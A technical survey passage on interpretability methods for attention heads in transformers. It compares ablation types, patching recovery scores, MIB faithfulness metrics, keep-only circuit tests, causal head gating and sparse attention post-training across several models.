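Comparisons between two lists also need a chance baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the top 200 connections chosen by two methods in two models. Of all the connections on at least one list, an average of 42% were on both. This is well above chance, since the overlap between shuffled lists exceeded 5.8% at most 1% of the time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the overlap between two other methods was 60% in a model with 70 million parameters and 28% in one with 1.4 billion.

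### What replaces the head

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else. The head's output on a prompt is *m* + *d*, where *m* is its average output over many prompts and *d* is the difference from that average on this prompt. On another prompt, its output is *m* + *d′*. The table below shows how four common interventions change the residual stream. The last column gives the change along the answer direction for a head that contributes 3 on this prompt, 2 on average and 0.5 on the other prompt.

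| Intervention | Change to the stream | What stays in place | Change along the answer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −*m* − *d* | Nothing | −3 |
| Mean ablation | −*d* | The average output | −1 |
| Resample ablation | *d′* − *d* | Whatever the two prompts have in common | −2.5 |
| Sign inversion | −2*m* − 2*d* | The whole output, pointing the other way | −6 |

These figures leave out normalisation and the reactions of later layers. Even so, one head has four different effects.

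**Zero ablation** removes both the constant part of a head's output and the part that depends on the prompt. Later layers have always run with the constant part present, so removing it can disrupt them. A head that only supplies a fixed offset can therefore look as if it carries information about the prompt.

**Mean ablation** avoids this problem but can hide a real contribution. If every prompt in the sample calls for a name, the average output of a head that signals "a name comes next" includes that signal, so mean ablation doesn't remove it. The average can also be a vector that the head never produces. For example, a head that writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest has an average of 0.

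**Resample ablation** replaces the head's output with its real output on another prompt. Mueller and colleagues use it throughout their benchmark, with a fixed partner prompt for each test prompt. The choice of partner determines what the test measures. In their example, replacing a name in the "Mary and John" sentence with a random one turns the task into choosing the correct name over a random name. If the partner has the opposite answer, the model loses the head's evidence for the original answer and gains evidence for the opposite one. When the partners are random, *d′* averages to zero, and the average change along the answer direction is the same as under mean ablation.

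A head's real output on one input can still be out of place in a run on a different input. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts values in tables. They altered some of its inputs and copied single heads' activations from the intact run into the altered one. For two late heads, this moved the prediction further from the intact result, by 25.5% and 18.5% of the original gap. They think the two runs had diverged too far by those layers for the copied activations to fit.

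**Sign inversion**, which Basile and colleagues used for Head Pursuit, flips the sign of a head's output but keeps all of its information in the residual stream. It therefore tests how strongly the head can affect the model's output, not how much the model depends on the head.

Mueller and colleagues also tried optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with a constant vector trained to do as little harm as possible. Any remaining damage is then hard to attribute to the replacement value.

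A researcher must also decide at which positions in the text to remove the head. Removing it only at the last position leaves its output at earlier positions intact, and later heads can still use that output.

### Two cases where projection and removal agree

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer with eight heads per layer to solve Sudoku puzzles. The model fills in a grid one token at a time, with each token standing for one digit in one cell. Several heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one part of the grid, such as a 3-by-3 box or a group of three columns. Their outputs, when projected onto the tokens, lower the scores of digits already in that part and raise the scores of missing ones.

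The projection implies that removing such a head should make illegal digits more plausible in its own region of the grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three heads with its average over 1,280 puzzles, at the marker that ends the list of given digits. They measured how the logits of illegal digits changed in each head's own region and in another region of the same type.

| Head | Its region | Change in its region | Change elsewhere |
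|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| Layer 5 | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| Layer 6 | Centre box | +0.937 | −0.108 |

A logit increase of 1.69 makes an illegal digit about 5.4 times as probable relative to any token whose logit stays the same. The comparison region works like an unrelated task within the same puzzle. Removing the head did not simply make the model worse at Sudoku everywhere, because illegal digits in that region became slightly less plausible.

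But the control varies the region and keeps the same head. Removing a different head from the same layer might also have raised the logits of illegal digits in columns 4–6, especially since Kniazev and Fijalkow found that several heads share some regions. Because they measured logits, the table doesn't show whether the model would have made an illegal move.

An older case concerns two heads from the "Mary and John" circuit. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. When the false statement came first, the model preferred the false answer in 96% of cases.

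Ortu and colleagues projected each head's output onto the difference between the false and true answers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name-movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, supplied about 70% of the contributions that favoured the true answer. Both heads attend to the false answer, "Google", and help the true answer, "Apple", mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the model gave the true answer on 0.65% of prompts, down from 4.13%.

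The opposite intervention, multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by five, raised the share of true answers to about 50%. An effect in both directions is better evidence than a drop alone, because general damage to the model could explain the drop but would be unlikely to make true answers ten times as common.

The removal test was less thorough. Ortu and colleagues' main text doesn't report what replaced the heads' outputs or what happened when they removed other heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 pairs with one head from each of these two layers, so they could have removed every pair for comparison. The score is also coarse near zero, because "Google" already scores higher than the competing answer on most prompts, and a larger gap on those prompts would not change the percentage.

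Agreement is easier to get for these heads than for most because they sit in the last two layers, where few later components can alter their effect. Agreement for the Sudoku heads is stronger evidence because several layers follow them.

### Equally focused heads with different effects

Removing heads can also reveal differences between heads that look alike in an attention diagram. Gupta and colleagues studied TabPFN-2.5, whose 18 layers each have three heads for combining the columns of a table. They measured how focused each head's attention is using normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the attention goes to one place and 1 if it is spread evenly.

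On a task where the answer was *a* × *b* + *c*, two heads in the first layer both had an entropy of 0.22. Removing one changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in the model, while removing the other had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues don't state what replaced a removed head's output, but both heads went through the same procedure, so their effects can still be compared.

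Their wider conclusion is less secure because it treats heads with the same number in different layers as one head, though each has its own weights. They say the most important layer for "Head 2" moves from the first on this task to the seventeenth on a harder one. But the first-layer head had nearly the same effect on the harder task, 0.066 standard deviations, so a simpler reading is that it mattered on both tasks and that a head near the end also mattered on the harder one.

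### How the score changes the verdict

Three papers from 2024 studied the choice of test itself. Zhang and Nanda compared ways of patching activations and recommended the logit difference as the measure. Miller and colleagues examined faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and stressed how much the result depends on the test's design. Shi and colleagues proposed hypothesis tests for whether a supposed circuit qualifies as one.

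Ratios cause particular trouble. Patching results usually appear as a recovery score, which divides the change caused by the patch by the gap between the intact and altered runs:

$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here *m* is the measured output, such as a logit difference. A score of 1 means that a single patch restored the original result. When the gap is small, even small changes in *m* produce very large scores.

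Rai and Ganguly's most important head had a recovery score of 4.25. But altering the jets hardly changed the model's average logit difference, which went from 0.021 to 0.089. The score's divisor was therefore −0.068, so a score of 4.25 corresponds to a change of only about −0.29 in the logit difference. Zeroing the same head lowered the logit difference by 1.49 on top-quark jets, which is much better evidence that the head matters.

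Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem. On their harder task, replacing some inputs with random numbers raised some predictions and lowered others, so the average gap was close to zero. The recovery scores were sometimes large, but they changed with the random seed. Gupta and colleagues instead based their results on adding a fixed amount to ten inputs, which gave a clear gap of −1.81.

### The MIB benchmark

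Mueller and colleagues built MIB so that researchers could compare methods under the same conditions. It covers four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known circuit. A method ranks the model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark then keeps the top-ranked part, replaces everything else with its value on the partner prompt, and measures faithfulness:

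$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full model and ∅ the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Mueller and colleagues measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways:

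$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

Here *C_k* is the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. The difference matters for heads like the negative name-movers. Leaving them out makes a circuit favour "Mary" more strongly than the model does, so *f* goes above 1. This raises both scores, which counts as better on CPR but worse on CMD.

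For a single set of circuits, CMD must be at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so the two scores can't both be excellent if CPR is far above 1. Yet Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for one leading method on GPT-2 small. These must come from different selections, presumably one that favours helpful parts and one that also includes harmful ones. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) lists a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03 for the same method, model and task, which is consistent with a single set of circuits.

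*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that most of one method's lead in CPR on MIB came from the parts of the faithfulness curve above 1. That method had the best CPR and the worst CMD of those compared when both were computed from faithfulness.

The replacement value also affects the ranking of methods. MIB tests every circuit by resampling. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, a fast approximation called edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used resampling to choose the connections. Its CMD was about 0.3 when it used averages or optimal constants, and random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues point out that circuits have an advantage when the selection uses the same kind of ablation as the test.

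They also found that measuring each connection's effect exactly, one at a time, did not always give the best circuit. In Qwen-2.5, the exact method's circuit had a CMD of 0.49 on the same task, compared with 0.02 for a gradient-based approximation. The exact method was slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the effect of changing many connections together is not the sum of their separate effects.

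Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers also scored poorly, with a CMD of 0.27 at best on GPT-2 small. This is partly because MIB's measure of circuit size counts all of a head's outgoing connections, even those the task doesn't use. A list of heads is therefore large by this measure, but the result doesn't show that it is a bad explanation.

In the 2025 shared task, three teams tried to improve on these results. The best entries combined the scores of several methods or dropped connections with unstable signs. On GPT-2 small, CPR rose from 1.85 for the leading gradient-based method to 2.43, but CMD was already low and had little room to improve, falling from 0.03 to 0.02. The entry that dropped unstable connections did well on most tasks but had a CMD of 0.45 for Llama's multiple-choice answers, compared with 0.14 for the gradient-based method. It is hard to tell how meaningful that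 difference is with 50 test questions.

### Signs of a failed test

| Problem | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The ranking reflects luck | The damage shrinks on fresh prompts, or resampling the selection prompts changes the list |
| Any heads from those layers would do | Random sets with the same number of heads per layer do similar damage |
| Removal harms the model in general | Scores on unrelated tasks fall too, or the output stops making sense |
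| The head supplies only a constant offset | Zero ablation does damage but mean ablation does not |
| The partner prompt determines the result | A different kind of partner prompt changes the ranking |
| The score is too coarse | Accuracy stays the same while the logit difference moves |
| The divisor is close to zero | Recovery scores are far above 1 or change sign with the random seed, while the raw changes are small |
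| The circuit leaves out opposing heads | Faithfulness rises above 1 |
| Other heads take over (self-repair) | Removing heads one at a time does little, but removing them together does a lot |

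## How many heads are enough

Ablating the heads on a list shows whether a behaviour depends on them, but not whether the list is long enough, because heads outside it may contribute just as much to the behaviour. To test that, a researcher keeps the listed heads and ablates all the others, as Rai and Ganguly did with their six heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three requirements for a circuit in their study of the "Mary and John" task. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*X*) the average logit difference when only the components in *X* are left intact.

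**Faithfulness** requires *F*(*C*) to be close to *F*(*M*). A keep-only test measures this directly.

**Completeness** requires that removing any subset *K* of the circuit's heads have a similar effect on the circuit and the full model, so *F*(*C* without *K*) should be close to *F*(*M* without *K*). A faithful circuit can fail this test if a head outside it takes over when *K* is removed, because the full model then keeps working and the circuit does not. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so researchers can only test a sample.

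**Minimality** requires that for each head *v* in the circuit, there is some subset *K* of the other heads such that, once *K* is removed, also removing *v* clearly changes *F*. A head that does nothing in the intact model can still pass if it matters once its substitutes are removed.

A head can be necessary for a task without being sufficient. Suppose one head finds the right name and another copies it. Removing either breaks the task, so both are necessary, but the task also fails if only one of them is kept. A head can also be sufficient without being necessary. If two heads can each do the whole task, removing one leaves the other to do it.

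Besides random sets, a keep-only test needs the score with no heads as a baseline, because the embeddings and MLP layers stay in place and may perform part of the task on their own.

### Four heads out of 192

*Borrowed Geometry* reports tests in both directions on Gemma-4-31B. The study uses six of the model's 60 layers, which together have 192 heads, and leaves their weights unchanged. A small trained interface feeds in bit strings and reads out answers. The four tasks are copying a string, recalling an item associated with a cue, adding binary numbers, and applying Rule 90, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The score is the share of wrong bits, so guessing gives 0.50.

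Four heads stood out because they attended strongly to matching words in English text and each was the most or second most damaging head to remove on at least one task. The table shows the error with different heads left intact and the rest set to zero.

| Heads kept | Associative recall | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 192 | 0.05 | 0.22–0.27 |
| All except the named four | 0.07 | 0.43–0.47 |
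| Only the named four | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Four random heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The model does little better than guessing on three tasks without the four heads, and no better than guessing on any of the tasks with only those four.

Associative recall barely depends on the four heads, although removing one of them, head 27.2, raised the error on that task by 0.097 in an earlier test. The paper attributes the difference to retraining, since a newly trained interface can rely on other heads that do the same job.

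The keep-only test can't distinguish a good set of four heads from a bad one, because four random heads and no heads at all also score at chance. Keeping the top 10, 20 or 50 heads would have shown how many are needed to restore performance, but the paper reports only sets of four.

A patching test on associative recall gives clearer evidence about head 27.2. The test replaced the head's activation with its activation from a run on a different input. The share of bits that matched the original answer fell from 94% to 56%, so the task depends on the head. But only 52% of bits matched the other input's answer, about what guessing would give, so patching the head did not transfer that answer.

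### A circuit for learning from examples

Gao and Gao found a behaviour spread over many more heads in their task of labelling a new sentence from examples marked "foo" or "bar". Each label stands for a class, such as sentences about animals or sentences about food. The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. In Qwen3-4B, they describe the computation as a lookup:

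1. About twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 read each example sentence and write its class at the label that follows it. That position then holds both the class and the label.
2. Sixteen heads in early layers detect repeated labels. Their signal draws later heads' attention away from the first token in the prompt, where it otherwise collects.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 22.10 and 23.26 write the class of the new sentence.
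4. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
5. Heads and MLP layers near the end of the model turn much of what the readers copied into logits. Some of it reaches the logits directly.

About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. This offsets the reader heads' bias toward recent labels. Removing 24 of the brakes raises the margin by 1.39 nats, but the model then tends to prefer whichever label came last.

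Two experiments separate the effects of the stored class and the stored label. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats on six-example prompts. Copying only the keys at the label positions, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop, so the class affects where the reader heads attend. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reversed the answer, and the values in the same layers accounted for 86% of that change, so the label affects what those heads write.

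No single head in this circuit is essential. Gao and Gao replaced each head's output at the last position with its average, one head at a time. Head 23.26 had the largest effect, 0.14 nats, and the largest effect for any reader was 0.09 nats. But removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02.

Llama-3.2-3B is a more extreme case. Of 288 heads tested one at a time, none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. Gao and Gao then took the 24 heads whose individual removal had raised the margin most and removed them together on fresh prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

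### The gain bound

Gao and Gao explain the large number of heads by how little each one can write. They start from a limit on a head's direct contribution to the margin:

$$\text{contribution}_i \le \frac{m_i \,\big\|W_{OV}^{(i)}\,\Delta v\big\|\,\|w\|}{\rho}$$

Here *mᵢ* is the head's attention to the relevant labels, Δ*v* is the difference between what the two labels' positions hold, and *W*_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices. As before, *w* is the answer direction and *ρ* is the final normalisation scale. This is the same limit that a head's norm set on its projection in the three-head toy case.

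If no head can contribute more than *β*, it takes at least *M*/*β* heads, rounded up, to produce a margin of *M*. No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts can take as few as four, because a head that goes from +0.2 to −0.2 changes the margin by 0.4 nats.

The figure of 1.3 fits the change in margin between prompts better than the margin itself. Replacing the final sentence with one of the other class, which Gao and Gao call a class flip, changed the margin by 1.33 nats. The intact margin in their decomposition averaged only 0.68, which four heads could produce under the bound.

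The actual number is much higher than either minimum. In Qwen3-4B, 14 heads account for half of the direct change in a class flip, and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, 8 heads account for half and 45 for 80%.

Gao and Gao argue that a single reader's attention already distinguishes the two classes, so the model must use many heads because each head's output is limited. Their follow-up tests give this limited support. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24.

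Gao and Gao also tested whether amplifying a few readers could make up for removing the rest. On prompts with rare-word labels, doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats, so stronger output helps. Removing the other seventeen of their twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four brought the margin back only to 0.46 below normal, and multiplying it by eight made the margin worse. If the model lacked only output strength, amplification should have restored more of the margin. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information these three lack, but they leave open why training spread it out.

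The bound also covers only what a head writes directly to the logits, so it limits how few heads can write the final answer. When Gao and Gao blocked the routes through late attention heads and late MLP layers, only about a third of the readers' effect remained. Later components could in principle amplify the output of a few readers, so the bound does not limit how few heads can look up the answer.

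### Keeping only the named heads

For the keep-only test, Gao and Gao kept 67 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads and replaced the output of every other head, but only at the last position. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels and assumes the labels are already in place.

The first attempt used each head's average output on ordinary text as the replacement value. The margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 nats with rare-word labels such as "zorp", and from 0.55 to −0.88 with symbol labels such as "foo". By this test, keeping the named heads worked little or no better than keeping random sets of the same size (−0.83 and −0.79) or no heads (−0.82 and −0.81).

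The replacement value caused the problem. The average over ordinary text was 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as the average over the task's own prompts. Replacing the outputs of more than a thousand heads with the ordinary-text average pushed the residual stream so far from its usual range that the test no longer distinguished one set of heads from another.

Gao and Gao switched to outputs from other prompts in the same task with the same pair of labels. They also tested the 256 heads in layers 20 to 27 one at a time, which added eight heads to the list, and the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19, which added four more, for a total of 79. A later search, using meaningful words as labels, brought the list to 189. The table shows the margin in nats.

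| Heads kept at the last position | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. By the table's figures, the share is 49% for symbol labels and 59% for rare words. When averages over the task's prompts are used as the replacement, the shares are 60% and 77%.

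Part of the missing margin comes from layers 0 to 19. Removing all the unlisted heads there lowers the margin by 0.16 nats with symbol labels and 0.29 with rare words. But 636 of the 640 heads in those layers changed the margin by no more than 0.02 when removed alone. Their contribution is a sum of effects, each too small to justify adding that head to a list.

The last 110 heads came from prompts that used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. On these prompts, a model can follow the examples or choose the word that suits the sentence. To separate the two, Gao and Gao ran each prompt with the natural labels and again with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins measures how much the model follows the examples. In the intact model, this was about 2.9 nats. The earlier list lost 2.16 nats of this, while the 189-head list lost only 0.16.

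The researchers had predicted that searching the last eight layers would turn up at most ten new heads, but they found 37, in addition to 73 in the middle and upper layers. Their explanation is that many heads can move a familiar word such as "animal" to the logits, while only a few will copy an arbitrary label. How many heads are enough therefore depends on the labels, even when the model and the rest of the task stay the same.

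### An error in the control

Switching to prompts from the same task initially introduced a mistake, which Gao and Gao describe in an appendix. Their dataset stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and the code replaced a head's output with the output from the next row. On the main task, that row had the same sentences and the same correct class, but a different pair of labels.

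The ablated heads could therefore still pass on evidence about the correct class. The 79-head list seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels, but it fell 0.28 nats short of the intact model when the source was a genuinely different prompt.

In the dataset with meaningful labels, the next row could contain the same sentences with the two labels swapped. When it did, the same code inserted evidence for the wrong answer and made the list look worse. The error had no consistent direction, so comparing results across datasets would not have given a simple correction. The averages had a related problem because they mixed prompts with different labels.

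A replacement prompt has to have the same format as the test prompt but differ in the information that the ablation is meant to remove. Here, the order of rows in a file was enough to make the two prompts share that information.

### When a list beats the full model

Even with the corrected control, the 189-head list scores higher than the intact model because the heads outside the list, on balance, reduce support for the correct answer. A circuit without the negative name-movers can exceed the intact model for the same reason. With symbol labels, removing the unlisted heads in layers 20 to 27 raises the margin by 0.40 nats, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raises it by 0.35. The list already includes many heads that lower the margin, but evidently not all of them.

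The higher margin makes the list less faithful. On symbol labels, the 79-head list is 0.28 nats away from the full model, and the 189-head list is 0.89 away. The MIB faithfulness formula, with the no-heads score as its zero point, gives the 79 heads 0.59 on symbol labels and 0.51 on rare words. It gives the 189 heads about 2.3 on both.

The longer list therefore performs better on the task but is a less accurate model of how Qwen3-4B does it. The 189 heads might be enough to explain why the model answers correctly, but an explanation of why its margin is 0.55 rather than 1.44 would have to include the heads that reduce the margin.

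Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the lookup happens, because removing everything else there no longer reduces the margin. Wang and colleagues' requirement is stricter, since the circuit and the full model should also respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. It is also unsettled whether the circuit is minimal. No reader is necessary in the intact model, but Gao and Gao did not test whether individual readers become necessary once others are removed.

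Similar tests gave lists of 107 heads in SmolLM3-3B (19% of its heads) and 111 in Llama-3.2-3B (17%), and both lists outperformed the intact models on average. The 189 heads listed for Qwen3-4B are 16% of its total, and Wang and colleagues' much shorter list for GPT-2 small contains 18% of its heads. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, but even a small share of a model's heads can still be a lot to explain.

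### One gate per head

Testing heads one at a time can miss a group of heads that replace one another. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts all the heads together. It freezes the model's weights and trains one gate per head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it.

Training the gates to predict the correct text opens them for useful heads and closes them for harmful ones. But a head with no effect gives the training no reason to move its gate either way, so the gate could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

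$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first sum measures how well the gated model predicts the target text *y* after prompt *x*. In the second sum, σ⁻¹(*G*) is log(*G*/(1 − *G*)), which increases as a gate opens, so a positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed. The push is weak so that prediction matters most.

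They first train the gates with λ = 0. From that common starting point, they train once with a positive λ to get the gates *G*⁺, and once with a negative λ to get *G*⁻. Comparing the two sets of gates gives three classes:

| Class | *G*⁺ (pushed open) | *G*⁻ (pushed closed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | *G*⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − *G*⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | *G*⁺ × (1 − *G*⁻) |

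A head whose gate is 0.95 when pushed open and 0.10 when pushed closed scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.86 for irrelevance. The irrelevance score is high because the gate moves whichever way it is pushed. If the gate stayed at 0.95 even when pushed closed, the head would score 0.95 for facilitation, because closing the gate would worsen prediction enough to outweigh the push.

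Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, running it ten times for each combination of model and task with different random seeds. As a check, they switched heads off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made that text more likely.

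In the next table, a head counts as part of a class if its score is at least 0.5. The last two columns show the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

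Mathematics uses about twice as many heads as syntax. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which takes several steps to solve. It also requires English, reasoning and mathematical notation, so "mathematics" here covers several abilities.

A single run reveals little about the syntax heads, as the last two columns show. About a quarter of heads are facilitating in a typical run, but only around 1% are in every run. Across all three tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run.

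If every run selected the same quarter of the heads, both syntax figures would be about 26%. If every run selected a random quarter, about 95% of heads would appear in at least one of the ten runs and almost none would appear in all ten. The actual figures of about 70% and 1% are closer to the random case, although the runs clearly favour some heads over others.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, with little overlap between them. Interchangeable heads would produce this pattern. If either of two heads can do a job, the push to close gates removes one, and the other becomes essential. Which one survives may depend on the seed, so a head can be facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next even though the model hasn't changed.

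Results from activation patching support this account. Nam and colleagues found that the heads it identified had much higher facilitation scores than the rest. They used each head's highest score over ten or twenty runs because a single run might pick a set that leaves out a useful head.

The evidence that each set suffices is less direct. The removal check starts from *G*⁺, which keeps as many heads open as possible, so it tests individual heads more than it tests whether the smaller set in *G*⁻ performs the task as well as the full model. Training also searches for gates that work well together, so it can find a set that the intact model doesn't normally rely on, as could the learned masks of 2019.

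A variant of the method shows that the relevant heads also depend on how the prompt presents the task. A model can turn singular nouns into plurals after seeing examples or reading an instruction. Nam and colleagues trained gates on five word tasks to preserve the model's performance with one format and disrupt it with the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task. When the sixth task was plurals and the gates were trained to disrupt performance with instructions, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% with examples.

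The separation was worse in the opposite direction. Gates trained to disrupt performance on prompts with examples lowered accuracy on those prompts from 98% to 0%, but they also lowered accuracy on prompts with an instruction from 98% to 21%. Some heads that produce the plural may therefore also help the model work out what the task is. A list of heads for "forming plurals" would depend on which prompt format the researcher chose.

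### Training a model to need fewer heads

If a model uses too many heads to explain, a researcher can change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) do this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* by training existing models further with a penalty on attention. They add an on-off switch to every connection between two positions in a head. The query and key vectors at those positions determine the probability that the switch is on. When it is off, the head's attention weight for that connection is exactly zero.

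Training then reduces the expected number of open connections as far as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a chosen limit. The procedure automatically gives more weight to prediction when the loss is above the limit and more weight to closing connections when it is below.

Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B. They set a target loss of 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. The finished models came within 0.01 of those targets with 0.22% of attention connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. In GPT-2, that averages far less than one connection per head at each position, so most heads read nothing at most positions.

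To count the heads needed for a task, they then ranked heads by the effect of patching each one, kept the top-ranked heads, froze the others at zero or at their average, and recorded how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. On a prompt that required GPT-2 to continue a repeated string of letters, the original model needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse version needed 9. On their main set of tasks, which included "Mary and John" sentences and a task about choosing a later year, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer individual connections.

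In another example, Draye and colleagues traced how internal features related to "large" influence the logit for "small" when GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carried 80% of that influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original.

These results show that a model of the same size can predict text almost as well with far simpler attention, but not that the original model already contains the simpler circuit plus heads that add nothing. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" and later-year tasks, and found that about 40% to 50% overlapped. They conclude that the extra training partly reorganises the computation instead of only pruning it.

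The overlap is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the length of the lists being compared. Two random lists of 9 heads out of 144 would share about 6% of their heads, but two random lists of 61 would share about 42%. The paper does give a chance baseline for connections. Their overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads, which suggests that the sparse model keeps only a little of the original's attention pattern.

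The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 for another 1.2 million steps on passages of 64 tokens, then compared the result with the original model. A copy trained for just as long without the penalty would show how much of the simplification comes from the extra training.

Fewer than 61 heads may be enough for the copying task in the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues kept heads in order of their individual effects, which can select several heads that do the same job. Searching for heads jointly, as Nam and colleagues do with gates, might find a shorter list in the original model without retraining it.

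## When projection and removal disagree

Direct logit attribution predicts the effect of removing a head only if the rest of the model stays the same. If other components change, a short list based on projection alone can leave out heads that act through later layers, and a list based on removal alone can leave out heads whose removal other components compensate for.

### Heads with no direct contribution

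*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) compares the two measures for single heads in open models. It studies one kind of mathematical mistake, in which a model gets a long calculation right except for one plus or minus sign. The tasks were determinants of 4-by-4 matrices and integration by parts.

They fed each model its own written solution, up to just before the wrong sign, and measured the lead, which is the logit of the wrong sign minus the logit of the correct one. A head that pushes towards the wrong sign makes a positive direct contribution to the lead, and removing the head should lower the lead by about that amount.

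| Model and task | Head | Direct contribution | Change in lead after removal | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 60.4 | −0.01 | +1.36 | +0.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 60.5 | About 0 | −1.01 | −0.45 |
| Phi-4, determinants | 36.33 | +2.89 | −0.46 | +0.01 |
| Phi-4, integration | 36.33 | +3.99 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | 77.44 | +0.36 | −0.17 | – |

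The second test used new problems for Gemma and repeated the original test for Phi. The paper describes the removal inconsistently. According to one appendix, the tests replaced each head's output with an average, but according to another, most of the tests used zero.

The two Gemma heads contribute nothing directly, but removing one raises the lead by about a logit and removing the other lowers it by about the same amount. Ranking Gemma's heads by projection would have been useless, because even the top-ranked head had a value close to zero. The effect of removal depends on the task. On new determinant problems, removing either head changed the lead by less than 0.2.

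This is more surprising because the heads are so near the end of the model. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and only the MLP in the same layer and one further layer come after these heads. A head can therefore be close to the output without acting on it directly.

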